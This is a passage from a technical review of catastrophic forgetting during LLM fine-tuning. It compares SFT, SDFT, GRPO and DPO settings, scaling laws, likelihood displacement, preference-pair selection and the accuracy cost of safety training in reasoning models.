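SFT is competitive with SDFT on the first two tasks but not on the bar exam. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a drop of at most 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points on the bar exam, against 18.5 for SDFT. SDFT was also less sensitive to the learning rate, with a wider range between the rate at which forgetting began and the rate at which it became severe. Even with SDFT, though, choosing the chemistry model by its new-task score alone led to an extra 3.2-point drop in earlier skills.

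Equal weighting can hide a large loss on one skill in the average. After SFT on the bar exam, the selected model had lost about 19 points on mathematics and 23 on instruction following. A developer who cares about mathematics would want a different selection rule. None of the nine tests targets rare facts, so a setting that looks safe on this suite could still make the model forget them.

Testing nine skills for every setting takes a lot of compute, but most of the scores rose and fell together across runs. Joshi and colleagues found that MMLU, mathematics and harmful-prompt refusal were enough to pick the same settings as the full suite on all three tasks. They also tried a search that starts with the smallest batch, lowers the learning rate if skill scores drop by more than 2 points and raises it otherwise. It needed 4 runs per task instead of 21 and found the best SFT setting for chemistry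 and tool use. On the bar exam, its choice fell 2.7 points short of the best sum.

### Rerunning the earlier comparisons

Joshi and colleagues also revisited the tool-use experiment from the SDFT paper, using its six benchmarks for old skills. SFT with a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 64 scored 67.35% on tool use and averaged 54.26% on the old-skill benchmarks. With a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 16, it scored 66.32% and averaged 63.54%. The second run was 1.03 points lower on tool use but about 9.3 points higher on old skills. SDFT scored 67.35% on tool use and averaged 64.39% on old skills.

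The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so a difference of 1.03 points is one question. The gentler run's scores varied by more than that between seeds, so there is no real evidence that it learned less. Joshi and colleagues used the same 97 questions to choose settings and to report results, which probably raises every method's score a little. The test also leaves out 32 of the 100 questions in the public benchmark it is based on, many of them hard ones with several dependent steps, and adds 29 on which fine-tuning improves scores more easily. These problems affect the tool-use scores but not the measured gap in retention, which comes from other benchmarks.

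Instruction following declined much more than general knowledge, as in the original SDFT experiments. The aggressive run's IFEval score fell from 73.3% to 40.1% and its programming score from 64.0% to 47.4%, while MMLU slipped from 71.8% to 70.5%. The main sweep showed the same pattern. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by an average of 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer and 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Joshi and colleagues suggest creating multiple-choice versions of the written tests to distinguish lost knowledge from difficulty in producing it.

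The researchers trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use. With the aggressive settings in both stages, SFT reached 64.26% on tool use but lost most of the chemistry. Changing only the second stage, to a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 16, preserved both the chemistry and the general skills about as well as SDFT did. The researchers had difficulty reproducing the full extent of SFT forgetting reported in the SDFT paper, even when they chose settings based only on performance on the new task, and they do not know why.

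They then reran four of Chen and colleagues' experiments with the released data. The table again shows gain and drop in percentage points, where a negative drop means an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
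| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The original settings use a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 5e-5 for the larger model and 1e-4 for the smaller. The gentler settings use batch sizes of 16 or 32 and learning rates from 5e-6 to 2e-5. This change alone removed at least 80% of the drop in existing skills in every row of the table. On MMLU, the models also learned more with the gentler settings, so the extra forgetting under the original settings brought no extra learning.

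SFT matches GRPO on both measures only in the first row, where GRPO's gain varied a lot between seeds (a standard deviation of 3.9 points). GRPO learned more in the second row, did better on both measures in the third and forgot less in the fourth. Tuning might improve GRPO further, since Joshi and colleagues gave it one learning rate and one batch size but adjusted both for SFT. They left out Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle on which GRPO had its largest lead, because the released SFT answers for it contain no written reasoning. The missing reasoning may partly explain why SFT did so badly on Countdown.

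Most of the difference in forgetting between SFT and GRPO in these four experiments came from the settings. A smaller difference remains, most clearly in the 1-billion-parameter model, and on-policy data is still a plausible cause of it.

### Why an earlier sweep found a trade-off

Chen and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that SFT usually needs a high learning rate to learn well and that this often causes severe forgetting. They based this on their Self-SFT runs, in which lowering the learning rate from 1e-4 to 1e-5 reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less, even after ten epochs.

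Self-SFT trains the model on its own correct answers, whereas Joshi and colleagues reused answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model could already write the self-generated answers, so it may learn less from them at a low learning rate. But runs at a high learning rate scored better on the same kind of data, so the data alone can't explain the shortfall.

Batch size is a better candidate. Both groups used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales gradients so that the length of each update depends mainly on the learning rate. Multiplying the rate by the number of updates therefore gives a rough limit on how far training can move the weights. For a dataset of 12,800 examples, about the size of the MMLU and instruction-following sets, the figures are:

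| SFT run on small models | Rate, millionths | Batch size | Passes | Updates | Rate × updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, high rate | 100 | 128 | 2 | 200 | 0.020 |
| Chen and colleagues, low rate | 10 | 128 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| Joshi and colleagues, gentle | 20 | 16 | 2 | 1,600 | 0.032 |

Ten passes at the low rate allow half as much movement as two passes at the high rate, and the gentle 1-billion-parameter runs of Joshi and colleagues allow more than either. Chen and colleagues' low-rate model may therefore have stopped short because large batches gave it too few updates. Their two rates were a factor of ten apart, and the gentle rate that worked for the small models, 2 × 10⁻⁵, lies between them.

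The third difference is the rule for selecting a learning rate. Chen and colleagues asked whether the low rate could match the high rate's best score, while Joshi and colleagues accept a slightly lower score if the model keeps enough of its old skills. The 1-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 points on instruction following and gained 16.9 points of retention, which is acceptable under Joshi and colleagues' rule but a failure under the stricter one.

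The original learning rates are also in some doubt. The appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper gives 5e-6 for the larger models, but Joshi and colleagues reran the training at 5e-5, the rate in the released script, and reproduced the heavy forgetting. Their own instruction-following run, at 5e-6 and a batch size of 32, lost only 1.6 points, so the published results more likely came from the script's rate.

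### How low the rate has to be

There is no fixed threshold for a low learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, recommend about 1e-6, a tenth of the lowest rate in the *RL's Razor* sweep. They fine-tuned models on MedCalc (medical calculations from a patient note) and ESCI (judging how well a shop's product matches a search), two tasks that open models do badly. They measured forgetting on IFEval, school mathematics and programming. The lowest rates generally gave the best combination of new and old skills.

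Lin and colleagues picked each run's checkpoint by its score on the new task alone, so the benefit of a low learning rate doesn't depend on a selection rule that rewards retention. They also report that the low rate still caused noticeable forgetting in some cases and did worse than higher rates on the new task in others.

They prove an upper bound on forgetting for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task. Under their assumptions, the rise in loss on old data is at most

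k₁ · Δ + k₂ · Δ² · λ

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. With invented values of Δ = 1, k₁ = 0.05 and k₂ = 0.5, the bound is 0.25 for λ = 0.4 and 0.07 for λ = 0.04. Smaller steps can't bring it below 0.05, because the first term doesn't contain λ. This fits the finding that low rates help a great deal but sometimes leave a remainder, although an upper bound can't show that the remainder is unavoidable.

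The paper's second theorem concerns hard tokens, which are tokens the model considers improbable before training. For a given tolerance of forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of hard tokens per example, so quadrupling the hard tokens halves the safe step. Consistent with this, models trained on ESCI to produce only the final label tolerated a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ as well as 1 × 10⁻⁶, while models that also learned written reasoning did not.

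The second theorem could reconcile the two sides of the dispute. A model's own answers contain few hard tokens, so on-policy training should tolerate larger steps than training on someone else's answers. SFT would then be safe only in a narrower range of learning rates, as Joshi and colleagues found when they compared it with SDFT.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that lowering the learning rate under a standard schedule reduced forgetting but failed to reach competitive accuracy on the new task. Its alternative, FINCH, is based on a bound on the forgetting caused by one update. The bound is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss on the current batch, so FINCH makes the rate inversely proportional to that square root. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1. The rate therefore starts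 low, when the answers are still unfamiliar to the model, and rises as the loss falls.

Independent evidence suggests that the early updates matter. Rofin and colleagues found that internal representations changed fastest in the first steps of fine-tuning, and that the differences between learning rates appeared then. Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting begin early, and inferred that training for fewer passes would not have prevented it.

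The experiments by Rofin and colleagues are also the closest of these to alignment. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and tracked six tests of general ability. They found the benefit of low learning rates at equal SFT loss in these runs, although every model lost some ability at every rate. However, they judged the fine-tuning itself only by training loss and did not test how good an assistant each model became, so their results do not show whether the low-rate models were equally well aligned.

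### What the sweeps say about distance

A low learning rate could protect old skills simply by moving the weights less. Joshi and colleagues tested this while looking for a warning sign of forgetting that requires no old benchmarks. They tracked the loss on the new task and the distance between the current and original weights, measured with three norms. Neither noticeably distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not.

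This is a problem for any explanation based on distance alone. The quadratic estimate ½ · D² · κ can still hold, but κ, the curvature along the path, would have to differ between the runs, with high and low learning rates moving the weights about equally far in different directions. Rofin and colleagues' preferred explanation, that large steps change more of the model's representations for each unit of loss removed, is compatible with this. The noise explanation is harder to reconcile with it, because it holds that noise causes forgetting by moving the weights farther. But a norm over billions of weights is a crude measure, and a small movement in a few sensitive directions would barely change it.

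Marek and colleagues found that rehearsal largely removes the need for a low learning rate. In small models trained first on English and then on Spanish, mixing English text into each batch allowed fine-tuning at a high learning rate with little forgetting. Training reached the target loss sooner, despite the extra text, because it needed far fewer updates.

They also tried this on an aligned model, Llama 3.2 1B-Instruct, which they trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Its pretraining data are private, so they substituted texts that the model generated when given only the marker that opens a document. These resembled web pages, articles and code. A penalty on KL(original ‖ tuned) over these texts almost eliminated the drop on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on pretraining text from OLMo 3, a different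 model.

Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than no rehearsal. Marek and colleagues suggest that it forced the model to learn another new distribution, whereas the penalty only trained it to keep its predictions unchanged. Developers who rehearse with public text instead of the real pretraining data could run into this problem.

### Batch size, passes and the amount of data

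With a fixed number of passes over the data, a smaller batch size means more updates. Joshi and colleagues found that, below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, a batch size of 16 generally matched or beat larger batches on the new task and caused no additional forgetting. Above that rate, the effect of batch size varied between tasks and methods. Small batches therefore help mainly by providing enough updates for the model to learn the new task at a low learning rate within two passes.

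A third pass at a low learning rate raised chemistry scores slightly and barely changed retention. The scores remained below the best from two passes at higher rates. This doesn't show that low rates can never catch up, because three passes give only 50% more updates than two.

Their datasets also show that the number of examples is a poor predictor of forgetting when other settings vary. SFT caused the most forgetting on the bar exam, which had the fewest training examples (1,501, compared with 2,674 for chemistry and 4,046 for tool use). But the learning rate selected by the combined rule was also higher for the bar exam, at 5e-5, than for chemistry (3e-5) or tool use (2e-5), and the legal answers may also have been less familiar to the model.

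Researchers have tried to capture the effect of training volume in scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many runs. An early one comes from Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, who fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Forgetting followed nearly a straight line:

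F = s − c · L

where F is the amount of forgetting, L is the loss on the fine-tuning task, and s and c are fitted constants. If c were 0.5, for instance, lowering L by 0.2 would always add 0.1 to F. Forgetting also increased with the number of updates and with the number of trained parameters, in both cases following a power law shifted by a constant. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither early stopping nor training fewer parameters avoids it.

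A straight line of this kind gives only one amount of forgetting for each value of L. Rofin and colleagues found that the amount at a given L depends on the learning rate, so s and c can't be the same for all rates. The law is best read as describing a single training recipe. Early stopping moves a model back along that recipe's line, while a lower learning rate can move it to a line with less forgetting at the same L.

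Later results also show that training fewer parameters does not guarantee retention. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. In Lin and colleagues' medical experiments at a learning rate of 1e-6, LoRA averaged 18% on the new task and 49% on the old ones across three models, compared with 53% and 69% for full fine-tuning. This comparison puts LoRA at a disadvantage because it usually needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The collapse of one model, Gemma 3 4B, also accounts for most of the difference on the old tasks.

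Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) include model size in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. Without any pretraining data in the mixture, their formula for the rise in pretraining loss is

A · D^β / N^α + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters in the model, and A, α, β and E are constants fitted for each subject area. More fine-tuning data increases forgetting, and a larger model reduces it.

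Take the invented constants A = 0.02, β = 0.4, α = 0.5 and E = 0, with D in millions of tokens and N in billions of parameters. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens raises the pretraining loss by 0.02 × 10^0.4 ≈ 0.050. With 100 million tokens the rise is 0.02 × 100^0.4 ≈ 0.126, so ten times the data causes about two and a half times the forgetting. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same 100 million tokens, the rise would be 0.126 / 8^0.5 ≈ 0.045, slightly less than for the smaller model on 10 million tokens.

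The formula applies less directly to alignment because Bethune and colleagues continued ordinary next-token prediction on text from a new subject, which involves no prompts, preferences or refusals. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, and in the sweeps, changing the rate can reduce forgetting more than a tenfold cut in data does in this example.

### Larger models

A larger model doesn't remove the need to tune. Joshi and colleagues repeated their sweep on Qwen 2.5 14B and again found that settings with similar gains ranged from negligible to catastrophic forgetting. With the combined rule, SFT and SDFT came out as follows:

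| New task, 14B model | SFT: gain / drop | SDFT: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 26.5 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 3.1 |
| Tool use | 7.6 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 2.0 |
| Bar exam | 19.9 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 3.0 |

The bar exam was again the task on which SDFT did better. SFT lost 5.3 points there, compared with 9.9 at 7 billion parameters, but its mathematics score still fell by almost 20 points. The two models had different starting scores and selected learning rates, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

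Marek and colleagues isolated the effect of model size more carefully. They pretrained small models of several sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on new text. The larger models forgot less, with or without rehearsal, though rehearsal made much more difference than size. They attribute the larger models' advantage to spare capacity, since a model that is already full must lose old information to store new information. The estimates they cite put a modern language model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so their 6-million-parameter model holds at most about 3 megabytes.

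The models in the Joshi sweep are probably not full in this sense. Gentle SFT on MMLU raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by 12 points and slightly improved its other skills. If the model were full, no setting could have added a new skill without a corresponding loss.

### Longer pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make the final model worse. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been the better model before tuning. This was the first report of catastrophic overtraining, which they attribute to a growing sensitivity to any change in the weights. According to Rofin and colleagues, the paper left the cause of that sensitivity unclear.

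Rofin and colleagues tested whether the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining increases sharpness, which they estimated by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Most developers lower the rate gradually, which makes it hard to separate its effect from that of training on more tokens. SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B are more informative because their developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall.

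They then fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from different points in pretraining for the same number of steps. Forgetting at high fine-tuning learning rates jumped at the point where the pretraining learning rate began to fall, and so did the change in internal representations. If the number of pretraining tokens were the direct cause, forgetting should also have grown steadily during the long phase when the pretraining learning rate was constant.

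The timing is good evidence for the learning-rate explanation, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it is a correlation. Lowering the rate also makes pretraining loss fall quickly, so the model learns a lot in that phase, and the capacity explanation might predict a jump at the same point. Marek and colleagues compared matched models and found that high pretraining rates reduced forgetting, which favours the sharpness explanation.

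Capacity probably matters more at the extremes. Marek and colleagues extended their Spanish experiment to more pretraining lengths and penalty strengths. With a weak penalty, every version of the 6-million-parameter model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the versions pretrained longest still missed the target after 100 passes through the data. The most heavily trained model in their study was trained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B at 3 trillion tokens.

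Springer et al. and Rofin et al. both observed that overtraining is most visible when fine-tuning uses a high learning rate. A rate that was safe for an early checkpoint can therefore be too high for the finished model. Rofin et al. recommend using the smallest fine-tuning rate that does not hurt performance on the new task, along with pretraining methods that limit sharpness, such as a shorter learning rate decay.

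## Controlled experiments with preference and safety training

Most of the experiments so far taught a model a new task by rewarding good answers. In DPO, lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also make answers that nobody marked as bad less likely.

### The DPO gradient

The DPO loss is −log σ(β · m), where m is the amount by which training has increased the model's lead for the preferred answer w over the rejected answer l:

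m = log [p(w) / b(w)] − log [p(l) / b(l)]

As before, p is the model in training and b the reference model. A gradient step moves the weights in proportion to

β · σ(−β · m) · [∇ log p(w) − ∇ log p(l)]

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises log p(w) and lowers log p(l). The factor σ(−β · m) weights the pair. Training starts with p equal to b, so m is zero and every pair has weight ½, including pairs the reference model already ranks correctly. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.27 at m = 10 and to 0.05 at m = 30. At m = 30, the ratio of p(w) to p(l) has grown about ten trillion times, but for answers of 300 tokens that is only a tenth of a nat per token.

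### How the preferred answer can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. This couldn't happen if each answer had its own adjustable score, because DPO would then raise one score, lower the other and leave the rest unchanged. But in a language model, answers share weights. The last layer scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector and the hidden state, a vector for the text so far.

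Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". Training with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference of their vectors, (−1, −1). Each step of (−1, −1) changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +1.

| | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |
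| After one unit | 0.52 | 0.009 | 0.48 | 59 |
| After two units | 0.13 | 0.0003 | 0.87 | 437 |

The loss falls throughout training, yet the model ends up giving the opposite answer. "No" and "Never" are both negative answers, so the direction that separates them also points towards "Yes".

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They trained three models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

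| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers with another meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. The dangerous cases were pairs of near-synonyms.

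For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states along each answer to get a vector a for the preferred answer and r for the rejected one. Their similarity score is a · r − a · a. The same formula gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the token vectors in the invented example, and the score of "No" falls because this value is positive. Pairs with high similarity scores contributed most to displacement.

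In the same study, direct preference training meant to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe prompts instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this better than adding an SFT term to the loss. This is a loss of safety behaviour, so it's only indirect evidence about pretrained knowledge. But people often choose between two correct answers on style, and the same mechanism could then move probability from both to a false one.

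### Lowering answers that were already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024) study how an update on one prompt affects the answers to another in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. For a small step on prompt x, the change on another prompt x′ is, in the form that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives,

change in log p(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

where η is the learning rate. G describes how the loss pushes on the scores for the training prompt, K measures how much the gradients for the two prompts overlap, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. K plays the same part as the inner product in the two-weight model. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this kind of influence explains some hallucinations after fine-tuning, in which a model answers one question with facts from the training answer to another.

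They also describe a "squeezing effect" to explain why running DPO too long on off-policy pairs makes even the preferred answers less likely. Pushing one token down can make other tokens less likely too. Suppose that at one position in a rejected answer, the possible next tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the rejected answer uses C. Lowering log p(C) raises the scores of A and B in proportion to their probabilities, so A's score rises more than B's. After one large step, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.13 and 0.002. B has lost about half its probability, although it wasn't in the training pair.

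If C had started at 0.50, with A at 0.35 and B at 0.15, a step of the same size would have raised B to 0.19, because lowering C frees more probability when C starts higher. The side effect is therefore worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, likewise attributes the squeezing effect to such "easy negatives". If B is a correct but less common answer, the effect could make it harder for the model to produce something it knows.

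### Which preference pairs cause the most forgetting

Kim and colleagues measured how DPO affects general skills. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, with separate runs for its roughly 43,000 helpfulness pairs and 42,000 harmlessness pairs. Each run made three passes over its data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives the drop on each benchmark in percentage points.

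| Benchmark | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.6 | 8.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 9.9 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Average | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

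The two tests closest to factual knowledge, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, generally fell least. The losses on IFEval are again probably losses of earlier alignment.

Kim and colleagues then looked for the pairs responsible, using three features. The first is the reference margin, which is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer, both under the original model. If the averages are −1.2 and −1.5, the margin is 0.3. They converted the margin into a risk score that weights positive margins three times as heavily as negative ones, so margins of 0.1 and −0.3 get the same score. The other two features are length difference and similarity of wording. For each feature, they trained a separate Llama model on each of the five groups. Each cell below gives the average drop on the five benchmarks, followed by the gain in preference accuracy.

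| Group | Reference margin | Length difference | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

Only the reference margin gives a steady rise in forgetting, but the differences among its first four groups are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so one problem changes the five-test average by 0.12 points, and two or three could account for the rise from 0.08 to 0.37. The jump to 3.48 in the last group is much harder to explain this way.

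According to Kim and colleagues, pairs with a large positive margin cause drift without teaching the model anything, because it already prefers the right answer. They also claim that pairs with a large negative margin cause forgetting, because the weights must change a lot to reverse a strong preference. The small preference gain in the highest-risk group fits the first claim, but the experiment can't test the two claims separately because each group can contain margins of both signs.

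The DPO gradient supports only part of this argument. DPO does keep training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, because the weight σ(−β · m) depends on how far the model has moved since the start of training and ignores the original margin. But this also means that every pair starts with a weight of ½, so the starting weight can't explain why large-margin pairs do more damage than others. The cause must be the bracketed term or what happens to these pairs later in training.

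Easy negatives may be one explanation. When the margin is large and positive, the rejected answer is unlikely relative to the preferred one. The gradient of log p for a token with respect to that token's own score is 1 − p, so the push to raise a token weakens as the token becomes likely, while the push to lower an unlikely token stays almost at full strength until the pair's weight shrinks. This would also explain why Kim and colleagues found positive margins riskier than negative ones. Another possibility is that the extreme groups contain a disproportionate share of short answers, whose per-token averages vary more.

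They also argue that large length differences let DPO lower its loss through general changes to the model's writing. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a preferred answer of 300 tokens gains 6 nats and a rejected answer of 100 tokens gains 2. The preferred answer's lead grows by 4 nats, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. Forgetting should therefore rise across the groups, and it mostly does, apart from the dip in the fourth.

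They combined the three features into a selection method called BALIGN, which keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total risk. The table compares it with the full dataset and with a random 5%, again listing the drop in general skills first and the preference gain second.

| Training pairs | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
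| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| BALIGN 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Random selection alone removed at least half of the forgetting. With a batch size of 128, it cut the number of updates from about 1,000 to about 50. For Llama, those updates produced more than 80% of the preference gain, so most of the later training reduced general skills while adding little preference gain. BALIGN improved on random selection in all four comparisons, though by only 0.15 points of retention for Llama on harmlessness.

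The preference gain is a weak measure of alignment. It counts the test pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher total log-probability than the rejected one. Likelihood displacement can raise this count while the model moves towards answers outside the pair, so the results don't show that BALIGN produces a better assistant.

### When one stage undoes another

DPO usually follows SFT, and each stage minimizes only its own loss. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that the second stage therefore undoes part of the first, whichever stage comes first. They also argue that DPO's implicit KL penalty does not prevent this, because the preference data differ from the SFT data.

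Their proof covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order, in a model whose scores are linear in its weights. They show that for some pairs of datasets, a weighted sum of the two losses stays a fixed amount above its minimum however long each stage lasts. If each training step instead uses one of the two losses at random, the gap after T steps shrinks at least as fast as (log T)/√T. Alternating had the same advantage in the two-weight model. The proof shows only that such datasets exist, not how large the problem usually is.

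In experiments with Pythia 1B, again with DPO first, the final model was biased towards the SFT objective even with five times as much DPO as SFT. Fernando and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA, using a version of HH-RLHF for DPO and GPT-4's answers to instructions for SFT. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to one from the preference dataset.

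| Ratio of SFT to DPO | One stage after the other: MMLU / win rate | Random alternation: MMLU / win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 73.2 / 57.2 | 74.7 / 88.3 |
| 2 to 2 | 72.8 / 65.6 | 72.7 / 85.8 |
| 1 to 3 | 72.7 / 59.4 | 75.5 / 87.3 |

Training in separate stages gave win rates 20 to 31 points lower but MMLU scores at most 2.8 points lower, and at the even ratio its MMLU score was no worse. A second method, which trains on whichever objective is further from its optimum, scored lower on MMLU than separate stages at one of the three ratios. Harmon and colleagues classify the forgetting in these experiments as low, about 2% on MMLU. The comparison has no MMLU score from before training, so it can only show differences between methods. One stage here seems to weaken mainly the alignment behaviour learned in another, with little effect on pretrained knowledge.

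### The safety tax

Much larger losses appear in safety training of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen 32B Instruct trained on worked solutions. They gave it five passes of SFT over 1,000 safety examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, using one of two datasets:

- DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a refusal and the same one-sentence chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!"
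- SafeChain has long chains of thought, which its developers took from a DeepSeek R1 model, that consider the request before refusing.

The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader mathematics set (MATH500), then the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
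| Qwen 32B Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving it below that of the model before reasoning training. SafeChain halved harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points. Nearly half of SafeChain's loss comes from a 10-point drop on AIME, which is a difference of three problems out of 30. The loss contradicts the SafeChain developers' report that training on their dataset improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

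Huang and colleagues call the loss a safety tax and suggest that the trade-off may be unavoidable. Their tests on two more models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO 32B, don't fit that description well. After SafeChain training, LIMO lost 8.1 points on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The DeepSeek model lost only 1.0 point, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost less because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related model.

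Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on the smaller s1.1-7B. The paper shares an author with *Safety Tax*, so it isn't a fully independent replication. They had the model rewrite the reasoning and answers in each safety dataset in its own words, and kept the original when the rewrite was too long or commented on the instructions. They trained the model separately on the original and rewritten datasets, using the same settings. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

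| Safety data | Original wording: reasoning / safe answers | Model's own wording: reasoning / safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 / 99.5 | 48.7 / 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 / 98.4 | 44.1 / 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 / 98.4 | 42.3 / 98.4 |

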